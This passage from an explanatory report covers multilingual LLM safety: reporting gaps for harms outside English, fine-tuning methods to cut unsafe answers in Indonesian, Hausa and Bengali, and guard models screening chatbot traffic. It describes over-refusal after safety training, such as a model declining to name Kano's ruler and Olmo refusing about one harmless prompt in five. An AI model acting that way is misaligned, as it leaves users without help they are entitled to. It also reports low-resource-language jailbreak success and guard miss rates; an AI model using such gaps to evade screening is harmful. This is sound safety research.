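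An injured user's complaint can fail to reach the developer at several points. The user has to realise that the answer was wrong and find someone to tell. With an open-weight model, the deployer must then pass the report to whoever adapted or developed the model. Jacaranda's description of women with few formal channels for feedback suggests that many users would never make a report, although PROMPTS itself gives its users somewhere to write.

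The Hausa poison case is consistent with the argument. The failures became public because an academic at a British university looked for them during a contest and described them in English. But one case can't show what usually happens, and this one also shows that an open contest can uncover failures in a language that ordinary reporting might miss.

Gaikwad writes that it would count against the argument if reporting systems absorbed harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English. The paper doesn't test this. Its experiment with Llama shows only that unsafe answers were more common outside English. A direct test would compare how long the same failures in English and Bengali took to reach the developer, and how long they then took to correct.

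Gaikwad thinks developers have learned from past failures, and points to Llama's 9.3% unsafe-response rate outside English, which is far below the 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023 but isn't comparable to it. The 79% is the success rate of an attack that tried several low-resource languages and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the 9.3% is an average over single attempts on a different model. Newer models that refuse nearly all harmful prompts in dozens of languages are better evidence of learning, but they don't show whether incident reports contributed.

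On this evidence, incident records probably underrepresent harms outside English. Developers may also hear of those harms later, but Gaikwad's paper doesn't measure the delay. A deployer in Dhaka can't infer from an empty database that a model is safe in Bengali, or that Bengali speakers are being harmed unnoticed.

### The cost of having no model

The studies count answers, not injuries, which is the strongest reason for caution about all these harms. Inuwa-Dutse doesn't report that anyone ate rat poison, and Hu and colleagues don't trace a tweet to an attack. If reporting is as poor as Gaikwad argues, injuries could be happening without being recorded, but poor reporting isn't evidence that they are.

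Going without a model also does harm, and some of this harm is better documented. In Kenya, according to Jacaranda, 33% of women don't complete the recommended check-ups during pregnancy and 43% don't receive one after the birth. *Human–LLM Benchmarks for Bangla Dialect Translation* (Mahjabin, Ruhan and colleagues) notes that most public health guidance in Bangladesh exists only in standard Bengali, although millions of people speak Sylheti or Chittagonian, and describes this as a safety risk in itself. A model that works only in English would help these people even less than the standard Bengali guidance does.

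There is some evidence that PROMPTS helps mothers. AI4D, a programme for AI in developing countries, reports that the service has reached three million mothers, increased attendance at prenatal check-ups by 20% and doubled the use of family planning after birth. It also reports that 90% of high-risk cases now reach hospital care. But AI4D promotes the project, and its figures cover the whole service, including regular health messages and human staff. They can't show how much the language model contributed or how many of its answers were wrong.

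A fair evaluation would compare the model with what its users would otherwise have. For a woman in Kano who can't search the web, that may be a neighbour's advice or a long journey to a clinic, and either could be worse than a model that is usually right. For a patient in Jakarta who could phone a nurse, the same model might be worse than what she already has. The clinics could test this by introducing the model at some sites first, keeping the phone line at the others, and recording which patients received bad advice and which got no answer.

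## Training a small model to be safer in more languages

A developer adapting a model that gives too many unsafe answers in Indonesian can train it further on examples of how to handle harmful requests. A few thousand examples can remove most unsafe answers to similar prompts, but they can also teach the model to refuse harmless questions. Not every study has checked for this.

### Training on safe answers

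The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example pairs a harmful prompt with a safe answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of that answer more likely. The loss that training minimizes is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. If a refusal starts with "Maaf" (Indonesian for "sorry") and the model gives that word a probability of 10%, the loss is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Raising the probability to 80% cuts the loss to about 0.2.

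Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a safe answer in the target language for every prompt. Where annotators are scarce, a larger model can write the answers. Azmi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,014 answers in formal Indonesian and told it to reject prejudice or decline the request, and to explain why.

Azmi and colleagues then used LoRA to train Sailor2-8B, the least safe model in their test, for one pass through these examples. The table shows its unsafe answers before and after training, on 500 prompts that were not in the training set.

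| Area | Prompts | Formal Indonesian | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | 125 | 39 → 1 | 45 → 4 |
| Private or sensitive information | 86 | 36 → 0 | 29 → 2 |
| Discrimination and toxic language | 74 | 16 → 0 | 11 → 1 |
| Reliance on chatbots and mental health | 38 | 20 → 8 | 20 → 9 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 33 → 15 | 31 → 14 |
| Indonesian sensitivities | 123 | 57 → 11 | 60 → 15 |
| Total | 500 | 201 → 35 | 196 → 45 |

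Sailor2's rate of unsafe answers fell from 40.2% to 7.0% in formal Indonesian and from 39.2% to 9.0% in Javanese, although the training data contained no Javanese. Its unsafe answers in Sundanese fell about as much, from 178 to 45. In formal Indonesian, Sailor2 went from being the least safe small model to about the level of SeaLLMs-v3.

Training nearly eliminated help with crimes but only halved the unsafe answers about misinformation. A model can learn to decline a request for a fake document from a few examples, but it has to know that a health claim is false before it can correct it. It learns few new facts from training on 2,014 refusals.

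The test favoured Sailor2. Azmi and colleagues split a single collection into training and test prompts, so many test prompts probably resemble ones Sailor2 had trained on. GPT-4o both wrote the answers that Sailor2 learned to imitate and judged the results.

Sailor2 lost little general ability. Its scores on six Indonesian benchmarks changed by less than one point each, with the largest drop from 91.7% to 90.8%. But these benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they can't show whether the model would now refuse a patient's question about medicine. Every training example paired a harmful prompt with a safe answer, and Azmi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

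### Training on pairs of answers

Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The most common form in these studies is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(better) ÷ P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) ÷ P₀(worse))])

P is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy saved before DPO began. The function σ again turns its input into a probability, and β sets how quickly the loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

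At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If training makes the better answer 20 times as likely as before and the worse one a twentieth as likely, the difference between the logarithms is about 6. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.44.

The loss would be the same if the better answer had become half as likely and the worse one 800 times less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so training can lower it while making good answers less likely. This could make a model less fluent in a language it already writes badly.

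DPO also needs more data than SFT, because each prompt requires a bad answer as well as a good one. Machine translation tends to soften harmful language, so a bad answer may no longer be bad once translated into Hausa. Some developers avoid writing pairs by generating several answers in the target language and ranking them against the model's English answer. Zhang, Liang and colleagues point out in *CM-Align* that this method picks the wrong answers when the English answer is poor.

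Another option is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. A study of Singlish that combined this method with supervised fine-tuning reported a 99% reduction in toxicity, according to Lemofouet and colleagues' review.

### Fine-tuning in Hausa

Lemofouet and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B in their Hausa study. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and people corrected 3,000 of these for fluency, meaning, formality and local detail. The untuned model had seemed perfectly safe because it could hardly write Hausa, so the scores other than safety are the useful ones. A false refusal is a refusal to answer one of 200 harmless prompts. The helpfulness score gives half credit for a partial answer to one of those prompts, and the quality score gives half credit for a medium-quality answer to a harmful prompt.

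| Version | False refusals | Helpfulness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| SFT, 3,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

SFT taught the model to write better refusals in Hausa, but also made it refuse harmless questions. For example, the version trained on 3,000 examples declined to name Kano's traditional ruler. Adding 7,000 uncorrected translations reduced such refusals and improved the Hausa, so the extra text was worth having despite its errors. However, the version trained with these translations made up a name when asked about the ruler.

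Like IndoSafety's training set, the SFT data contained only harmful prompts with safe answers. False refusals rose from 9.6% to 40.5% after this SFT, so the retrained Sailor2 may also refuse more harmless prompts, though it started with a much better command of its language.

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model when to refuse but makes it less fluent. The DPO loss could have that effect, but both DPO versions scored almost the same as the untuned model on every measure. Like the untuned model, they even answered the question about *dahu* in Chinese. DPO may have undone the fine-tuning, or a technical fault may have left the fine-tuned weights out of the test. The published results don't show which happened, so they are weak evidence about DPO in Hausa.

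### Training with harmless examples as well

Neuwinger and colleagues used their MSafeTemp prompts to train four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and included harmless prompts from the start. Their full training set has about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers, and 1.85 million general instructions. Gemma-4-31B generated the helpful answers, and another model checked them.

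They also added short, harmless commands, such as requests to write or explain something. Without these, nearly every short command in the safety data would have come with a refusal, and a model could have learned to refuse short commands in general.

For DPO, each fine-tuned model produced its own answers, and a judge sorted them into pairs of a better and a worse answer. Fine-tuning had left few unsafe answers, so DPO mainly corrected over-refusal. For Apertus-8B, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless prompts, with a helpful answer marked better than a refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards making the better answer more likely, which guards against good answers becoming rarer.

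The table gives percentages before training, after SFT and after DPO. The first two measures are averages over all languages on the HarmBench prompts. GSM8K tests school mathematics in English.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
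| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |

Llama's unsafe-response rate fell by seven-eighths, and DPO removed most of the over-refusal that SFT had introduced. Both Apertus models ended up safer and less likely to refuse harmless prompts. Olmo also became safer, but it went from refusing one harmless prompt in 37 to refusing about one in five.

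Averages over languages hide some of the cost. These are Llama's results in the report's three main languages, before training and after both stages:

| Language | Unsafe, translated prompts | Unsafe, localised prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 30.8% → 2.4% | 20.8% → 1.1% | 0.3% → 10.6% |
| Thai | 20.2% → 1.6% | 31.9% → 0.0% | 1.0% → 6.3% |
| Indonesian | 14.6% → 1.7% | 9.1% → 1.0% | 6.1% → 4.8% |

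Llama refused almost no harmless Bengali prompts before training and about one in nine afterwards. That could be a bad trade-off for a health service, where harmless questions far outnumber dangerous ones. MSafeTemp's closely matched harmless prompts probably exaggerate the problem, and many of the new refusals after SFT were partial or hedged.

The gains are also largest on Neuwinger and colleagues' own test, whose prompts came from the same process as the training data. On MultiJail, whose prompts came from a different process, Llama's average outside English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. On a test of toxic text in many languages, Llama's score got slightly worse, from 4.4 to 6.1.

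### The lost mathematics

Llama's GSM8K score drops from 84.0 to 68.5, so it gets 15 or 16 more problems wrong in every hundred. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from the quality of the general instructions and how strongly the model was retrained.

They also trained base models on the safety data alone, and the results support the first suspicion. Llama's GSM8K score barely moved (56.0 to 56.3), and Olmo's rose from 75.4 to 80.8. Apertus-8B lost about five points, but the newer Apertus scored 67.6 before training, 66.8 after the safety data alone and 58.0 after the full mixture. Learning to refuse therefore seems not to have caused most of the damage. The general instructions made up about three quarters of the full mixture, and training on them probably weakened some of the models' existing abilities.

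Changing fewer weights, as Azmi and colleagues did with LoRA, might therefore reduce the loss. But they didn't test mathematics, so the two studies can't be compared directly on this point.

### Languages absent from the training data

Sixteen of the languages in MSafeTemp's HarmBench test were absent from the training data. Llama's unsafe-response rate in these languages fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost exactly as much as in the others.

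Many of the 16 languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is nearly the same as Croatian and Serbian, for example, and Galician is close to Portuguese. But the rate also fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known relatives. It fell less in some African languages. Apertus-8B's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa.

Training on a language did not always make the model safer in that language either. Olmo was trained on Amharic prompts, yet its unsafe-response rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The untuned model may have been too weak in Amharic to give harmful help, and training may have improved its Amharic faster than its refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues didn't test comprehension, so this explanation is a guess.

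*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduced RefusEU, a set of refusal data in 12 European languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B trained on it gave unsafe responses to 0.0% of prompts in MultiJail's three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), compared with 4.3% for the untuned model. This is impressive transfer if the model still answers ordinary questions in those languages, but MultiJail has no harmless prompts to test that.

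### Aligning representations across languages

If a model recognises harmful requests in English but responds to them less strongly in Bengali, developers can use an adapter to try to bring the model's internal representations of the two languages closer together. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* by adding a multilingual consistency loss to an existing safety-training process in one language.

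The model reads a prompt in English and in translation, and each version produces a hidden state, which is a vector. An extra training loss is high when the two vectors point in different directions and falls as they align. Safety training in English is then more likely to change the model's behaviour in Bengali too. The method needs translated prompts but no Bengali answers, so it suits cases where nobody is available to write them. Lemofouet and colleagues' review reports better transfer between languages, and their Hausa study describes safety learned in English carrying over to Swahili and Yoruba.

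Aligning the directions can help only if the model forms a usable representation of the translated prompt. Ivanova found that harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model may need training on more text in those languages first.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also trains a model without written answers in the target language, by having it learn from its own behaviour. The training data included only four of the ten evaluation languages, and the paper reports gains in the other six.

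*MPO* (2025) measures how much more strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one in its dominant language, usually English, then trains the model to show the same gap in other languages. Results vary with the model and the test. Neuwinger and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way did no better on MultiJail than the original (3.9% against 3.3%), while another group found large gains in Qwen models.

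### Editing the weights directly

That group, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, proposed a method that involves no training at all. It works as follows:

1. Run translated harmful and harmless prompts through the model and find "safety neurons", the internal units whose activity differs most between the two.
2. Record how these neurons respond to harmful prompts in English.
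3. Calculate a small change to their weights that makes harmful Bengali prompts produce a similar response.

The calculation minimises the sum of three quantities. For a single neuron with one input, it looks like this:

(harmful input × change − gap)² + γ × (harmless input × change)² + λ × change²

The gap is the difference between the English response and the Bengali one. The first term closes the gap, the second limits side effects on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change small. Suppose the harmful input is 2, the harmless input is 1 and the gap is 3. A change of 1.5 would close the gap but also shift the harmless response by 1.5. Setting γ to 1 and ignoring the last term gives a change of 1.2, which closes 80% of the gap and shifts the harmless response by only 1.2. A real model has thousands of inputs, so the calculation can often produce changes that affect harmful prompts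 much more than harmless ones.

Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 harmful prompts per language. The table gives the number of Bengali answers that a guard model labelled unsafe.

| Model | Original | Edited | MPO | MPO and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 179 | 144 | 152 | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 157 | 112 | 67 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |

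Editing helped every model in Bengali but left Qwen2.5-7B with an unsafe-response rate of 19%. Combining the edit with MPO lowered that rate to 3.5%. In Hebrew, the edit made both Llama models slightly worse.

The edit hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's multilingual mathematics score (32.0 to 31.6). A low over-refusal rate would be more reassuring, because the edit is most likely to affect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The results are also sensitive to the choice of sample prompts. With one poor choice, Llama-3.2-1B's mathematics score fell from 18.6 to 0.1 and its average unsafe-response rate rose from 28% to 69%.

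According to Lemofouet and colleagues' review, Shin and Hwang (2026) improved the MultiJail results of a model specialised in a low-resource language, without further training, by copying into it the layers most involved in safety from a well-aligned model.

### Who can afford each method

A firm like the one in Jakarta could do LoRA fine-tuning. Lemofouet and colleagues used two data-centre GPUs, which a small company can rent. They probably spent more on people than on the GPUs. Each of the 3,000 corrected examples had a prompt and two answers, and if each example took ten minutes, the corrections would take 500 hours.

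Neuwinger and colleagues trained on 128 GPUs, far more than most regional developers have. But they have released their data, so others don't have to produce their own, and a smaller training run may be enough. They trained Llama and Olmo on only 400,000 of the 2.26 million examples, and both models still became much safer. Filtering the data also helps. In a Hindi study that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed, 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

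Weight editing needs the least computing and no written answers, but it requires someone who can work with a model's internals and notice when an edit has broken something, and a clinic is unlikely to employ such a person. Whichever method is used, whoever adapts the model still has to pay native speakers to check the finished model on harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

### Whether one standard language is enough

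*MPO* treats safety guidelines as universal principles that can reasonably be carried over from English. That is mostly right for requests such as help with fraud, but some harms matter more in one place than another. Lemofouet and colleagues dropped copyright, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse from their Hausa data as irrelevant to local users, while IndoSafety added separatism and religious insults. A model can't learn safety rules from English data if the people who wrote the data didn't consider them.

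IndoSafety's success in Javanese shows that local training examples in the national language can protect speakers of related languages from the same harms, but not that training in formal Indonesian is enough for the whole country. About 919 of its 2,014 training prompts concerned specifically Indonesian subjects, and the Javanese test prompts were translated from Indonesian. The result therefore provides little evidence about harms that Javanese speakers would have raised themselves, or about what Sailor2 would have learned from generic prompts alone.

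Making a model respond safely to prompts with local names seems to be the easier part. After training, Llama's unsafe-response rate on localised prompts fell from 10.5% to 1.3% in the languages absent from MSafeTemp's training data. Oppong and colleagues found that a model represents literal and localised prompts similarly, which may be why refusals learned from one kind extend to the other.

Unfamiliar situations are harder to cover. Neuwinger and colleagues didn't test their trained models on anything like BanglaSafe's requests for newspaper reports. Someone adapting a model could add such requests to the training data, along with harmless requests for reports on the same crimes, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid journalism.

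Preventing some local harms requires improving a model's knowledge instead of training it to refuse. A model that describes *fiya-fiya* as moringa leaf needs training on Hausa text that identifies *fiya-fiya* as an insecticide, or on examples that teach it to say when it doesn't recognise a word.

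## Screening prompts and answers with guard models

A clinic that can't afford to retrain its model can add a guard model. The guard checks each question before it reaches the model, each answer before it reaches the patient, or both. Because the guard is a separate program, the clinic can replace it without changing the model.

*SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. Software places the user's message in a template with a list of unsafe categories and tells the guard to begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe". The message goes through only if the first word is "safe". When a guard checks an answer, it usually receives the question as well.

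Blocking flagged messages is the simplest response, but it can leave someone who asks about suicide with only a fixed refusal. Tasawong and colleagues tested both blocking and passing flagged messages to the model with a warning to answer carefully, using Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B to protect Llama-3.1-70B. Blocking raised the share of safe responses from 85.4% to 95.0% but cut the share of prompts that got an answer from 81.5% to 61.6%. With the warning, 91.4% of responses were safe and 69.0% of prompts got an answer. Part of the fall in answers is desirable, because some of the prompts were harmful.

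### Choosing a threshold

A guard model's output includes a probability that the message is unsafe, and the deployer sets the threshold at which the service blocks it. Suppose a harmless question in Thai about how much paracetamol a child can take scores 0.3. The usual threshold of 0.5 lets it through, while a threshold of 0.1 catches more harmful messages but also blocks this question.

Tasawong and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 is often too high. For Llama Guard 3 8B and Google's ShieldGemma 9B, a threshold of about 0.1 best balanced missed harm against false alarms. On English prompts about Thai culture, Llama Guard fairly reliably scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, but it flagged only about a third of the harmful ones. Almost none of its flags were false alarms, so there was room to lower the threshold.

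The false alarm rate depends on what people ask. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless Thai and Indonesian prompts in one set drawn from safety tests. On SEALSBench, where the harmless prompts are ordinary instructions, Shan and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 1%. The hypothetical health service with 297,000 harmless messages a month would have roughly 36,000 of them blocked at the higher rate and 3,000 at the lower.

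The guard models that Tasawong and colleagues examined tended to give ambiguous prompts scores near 0 or 1, so a rule that sent messages with middling scores to staff would miss many ambiguous prompts.

### When the model and the guard fail together

A deployer might estimate the remaining risk by multiplying two error rates:

unsafe answers that get through = model's unsafe-response rate × guard's miss rate

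Llama Guard 3 8B missed about 41% of unsafe English prompts in SEALSBench and 50% of those in Southeast Asian languages. If a model answers 10% of harmful prompts unsafely and the guard misses half of those, users receive 50 unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful prompts.

That is correct only if the guard is no more likely to miss the prompts that the model handles badly. In this invented example, both do worse on local subjects:

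| Subject | Harmful prompts | Unsafe answers without a guard | Guard's miss rate | Unsafe answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar crimes | 800 | 40 (5%) | 40% | 16 |
| Local rumours and customs | 200 | 60 (30%) | 90% | 54 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50% | 70 |

The overall rates are still 10% and 50%, but 70 unsafe answers get through instead of 50. In the worst case, the guard would miss every prompt that the model answers unsafely, and all 100 unsafe answers would reach users. Pooling results from several languages can hide the same problem if the model and the guard are both weak in one of them, such as Burmese. A deployer can avoid the calculation by testing the model and guard together and counting the unsafe answers that get through.

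A guard that checks answers can catch some of what a prompt guard misses, but it also misses some harmful answers. When a harmful answer followed a safe prompt, Llama Guard 3 8B mislabelled the pair more than 99% of the time, often labelling both parts safe. It could miss failures like GPT-OSS-20B's answer praising the insecticide *fiya-fiya* as a health food.

### What SEA-SafeguardBench found

Tasawong and colleagues built SEA-SafeguardBench to test guards on the languages and cultures of Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Singapore's language in the test is Tamil. Every prompt also has an English version. The prompts come in three groups:

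- The general prompts come from English safety tests. Annotators corrected machine translations of them.
- For the "in-the-wild" prompts, native speakers chose local topics and wrote safe and harmful requests about them. One harmful request is for a post insisting that Thailand's sky lanterns don't disturb flights.
- The "content generation" prompts ask for material that encourages things people should not do in a given country. Four annotators labelled each one, and those without a clear majority became "sensitive".

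The researchers tested 11 dedicated guards, four commercial filtering services and nine general models told to act as guards. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a guard ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones across all thresholds. A perfect score is 100.

The table shows results for the general prompts. The percentages of harmful prompts caught and harmless prompts wrongly flagged are derived from the published scores and false-alarm rates. The last two rows come from a later run in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the researchers' own guard.

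| Guard | Thai ranking score | Thai caught / wrongly flagged | Indonesian ranking score | Indonesian caught / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.6 | 71% / 12% | 91.6 | 73% / 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 85.4 | 48% / 9% | 85.2 | 48% / 9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.1 | 36% / 5% | 85.7 | 40% / 4% |
| Gemma-3-27B as a guard | 88.5 | 97% / 51% | 88.0 | 96% / 54% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 92.4 | 86% / 24% | 92.1 | 88% / 28% |
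| SEA-Guard-8B | 94.7 | 89% / 25% | 94.8 | 93% / 31% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had almost the same ranking scores, but Qwen3Guard caught far more harmful prompts and raised about twice as many false alarms. Llama Guard 4 caught about 65% of harmful prompts in both languages, but its labels on Bengali answers barely agreed with those of other judges.

Scores on the general prompts averaged 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. Scores on the content-generation prompts were about 36 points lower than on the general prompts, in both English and the local languages. Tasawong and colleagues attribute that drop to the guards' poor grasp of local norms and taboos.

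Much of the difference in scores may come from the measure instead. A guard that scored prompts at random would get a ranking score roughly equal to the percentage of prompts that are harmful. The published false-alarm rates imply that this percentage is about 58% for the general prompts but averages 22% for the content-generation prompts, partly because the researchers counted "sensitive" prompts as safe. For Myanmar, only about 8 of the 215 prompts are harmful.

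The share of harmful prompts caught, which doesn't have this problem, also fell. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about half of the harmful content-generation prompts in Thai and Indonesian, compared with more than 70% of the general ones, at similar false-alarm rates. Chat models also had trouble with content-generation prompts. In Southeast Asian languages, the share of Gemma-2-9B's responses that were safe fell from 91.8% on general prompts to 76.4% on content-generation ones. Because guard and chat models both do worse on the same kind of prompt, multiplying their error rates is misleading.

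Telling a guard model to consider a country's norms helped only when the underlying model already encoded some knowledge of those norms. The instruction raised the average ranking score of a 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION model by 7.3 points on content-generation prompts in Southeast Asian languages, but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5 points.

### Guards trained for more languages

SEA-Guard comes in sizes of 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. Tasawong and colleagues trained it on about 870,000 machine-generated samples for each of eight languages, covering subjects such as food, festivals and politics. Thirty-two native speakers reviewed 100 samples each and judged about 8% of them poor in both writing and labelling.

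On SEA-SafeguardBench's cultural prompts, SEA-Guard-8B had an average ranking score of 79.5, compared with 74.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 73.1 for Llama Guard 3 8B. On answers, it was level with Qwen3Guard. Largely the same group made the guard and the benchmark, so results on other people's prompts are more informative. On SEALSBench's Southeast Asian prompts, SEA-Guard-8B scored 95.6, Qwen3Guard 94.4 and Llama Guard 81.8. SEA-Guard still leads Llama Guard there, but its lead over Qwen3Guard shrinks to about a point. These prompts are machine translations from English, so they don't test whether SEA-Guard's cultural training works beyond SEA-SafeguardBench.

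That training may also have made it too quick to flag local subjects. SEA-Guard-8B caught about 33 of the 35 harmful Indonesian content-generation prompts but also flagged 98 of the other 180. Some of the 98 are "sensitive" prompts that annotators disagreed about, but a newspaper or school could still find the guard hard to use.

Shan and colleagues built SEALGuard with far less data, fine-tuning SeaLLMs-v3-7B on 14,800 prompts made by translating English ones into nine languages. SEALGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 98%, 34 points higher than Llama Guard 3 8B's.

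This comparison used held-out prompts from SEALSBench, which also supplied the training prompts. The harmless prompts came from a collection of everyday instructions and most of the harmful ones from BeaverTails, so SEALGuard could have learned to tell the two collections apart by style. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 97%, which also suggests that the test was easy. A harder test would include harmless questions about poisons or fraud.

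In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter guard on the project's 386,000 samples, which include Thai but not Indonesian or Bengali. A language model first adapted English examples that had cultural content, and Google's service then translated them. Joshi and colleagues describe a process that needs no human input, with a manual check of a small sample, whereas Lemofouet and colleagues' review credits native speakers with validating the data.

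The cultural adaptation raised the average F1 score only slightly, from 81.7 with translation alone to 82.8. The finished guard averaged 84.2, well above Llama Guard 3 8B's 63.9 but only a point above PolyGuard, a guard trained on translated and naturally occurring text.

CultureGuard beat PolyGuard on all four benchmarks that neither team had made. At least two of these, MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming, contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. CultureGuard scored 5.4 points lower than PolyGuard on PolyGuard's own benchmark, which also includes harmless prompts.

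Joshi and colleagues also report that CultureGuard works in more than 20 languages, but most of the unseen languages they tested are European. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test in ten African languages. Experts such as health workers and lawyers wrote questions, and language models used these to generate rules and conversations that followed or broke those rules. CultureGuard's F1 score fell from 86.8 in English to 69.9 on conversations in African languages. It still did better than Llama Guard 3 (44.5) and PolyGuard (60.5), but GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which can apply rules supplied by the deployer, scored 84.9.

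### Translating into English first

A deployer can translate each Thai message into English and screen it with an English guard instead of finding one that works in Thai. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared combinations of translation and classification with classifiers that work on the original text. The task was to find toxic comments in 17 languages, including Thai.

The best combination of translation and classification beat the best off-the-shelf classifier in 13 of 16 languages. Translation won in only three of the seven languages where a classifier had been trained on the same kind of local text. In low-resource languages, translating and then classifying beat asking Llama-3.1-8B to judge the original text in six of seven cases. But compared with a multilingual classifier, translation helped most in better-resourced languages, where the translations are also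 better. The study also tested older classifiers on comments, rather than current guard models on chatbot requests.

A translator can also refuse to translate the messages that a guard most needs to check. Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate some toxic comments, although further training on translation eliminated the refusals in the sample that annotators checked. Dan and colleagues warn that translation is especially likely to change the meaning of dialect and of text that mixes languages. An English guard would miss a harmful request if the translation made it sound harmless, as when a mistake in MultiJail turned hot-wiring a car into warming one up.

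The content-generation prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench began in English, so the English versions show roughly how a guard model would do with near-perfect translations from Thai. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 39 of the 76 harmful prompts in each language, but it wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 harmless ones in Thai and only 5 in English. Its ranking score was 67.2 in Thai and 80.1 in English. SEA-Guard-8B, which was trained for the region, scored 80.6 in Thai. An English guard with excellent translations and a lower threshold might therefore do about as well on Thai prompts as a regional one.

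The Indonesian results favour the regional guard somewhat more. SEA-Guard scored 70.1 on the Indonesian versions, while Llama Guard scored 44.6 on them and 64.7 on the English ones. Real translations would be worse than the English originals, particularly for slang and local names. Even a correct translation doesn't show that a rumour is false or a custom is sacred.

### The language of the rules

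Some guards accept a written policy from the deployer, so a clinic could define what counts as unsafe advice for its patients. The language of that policy can change the result. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test by Mozilla.ai, used 30 questions about seeking asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three chat models answered them, and three guards checked the answers against the same policy, written in both languages.

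The policy covered dangers that a general safety list would miss. For example, telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy sounds harmless but could expose them to arrest.

Glider, a guard that scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by at least two points in 22 to 32 of every 60 cases when only the policy's language changed between English and Farsi. Its scores were generally closer to a human reviewer's with the English policy. With the Farsi policy, its explanations sometimes included names that weren't in the answer. The researchers ran Glider only once, so some of the changes may be random. GPT-5-nano, which they ran three times, switched between accepting and rejecting an answer in about 10% to 21% of cases.

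FlowJudge was much steadier, with changes that large in no more than two of 60 cases, but it was also lenient. For two of the three chat models, its scores exceeded the human reviewer's by more than twice as much in Farsi as in English. Only one person scored the answers, so small differences are uncertain.

All three guards also lacked a way to look up facts. The chat models gave inconsistent deadlines of around 15 and 30 days when asked how long a rejected asylum seeker in Milan had to appeal. FlowJudge's output described such answers as factual and fully compliant. A guard that can't look up facts could also approve a wrong medicine dose.

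Translating the policy can make a guard better or worse. In UbuntuGuard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's score on African-language conversations fell from 81.5 with an English policy to 52.0 with a translated one, while DynaGuard, a smaller guard, improved from 67.8 to 75.4. The clinics in Jakarta would need to test their policy in both Indonesian and English before choosing.

### Memory, delay and removal

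A guard with 8 billion parameters can need as much memory as the model it protects. Even SEA-Guard-4B takes about 8 gigabytes uncompressed. A four-bit copy would take about 2 gigabytes, but the deployer would have to test it separately.

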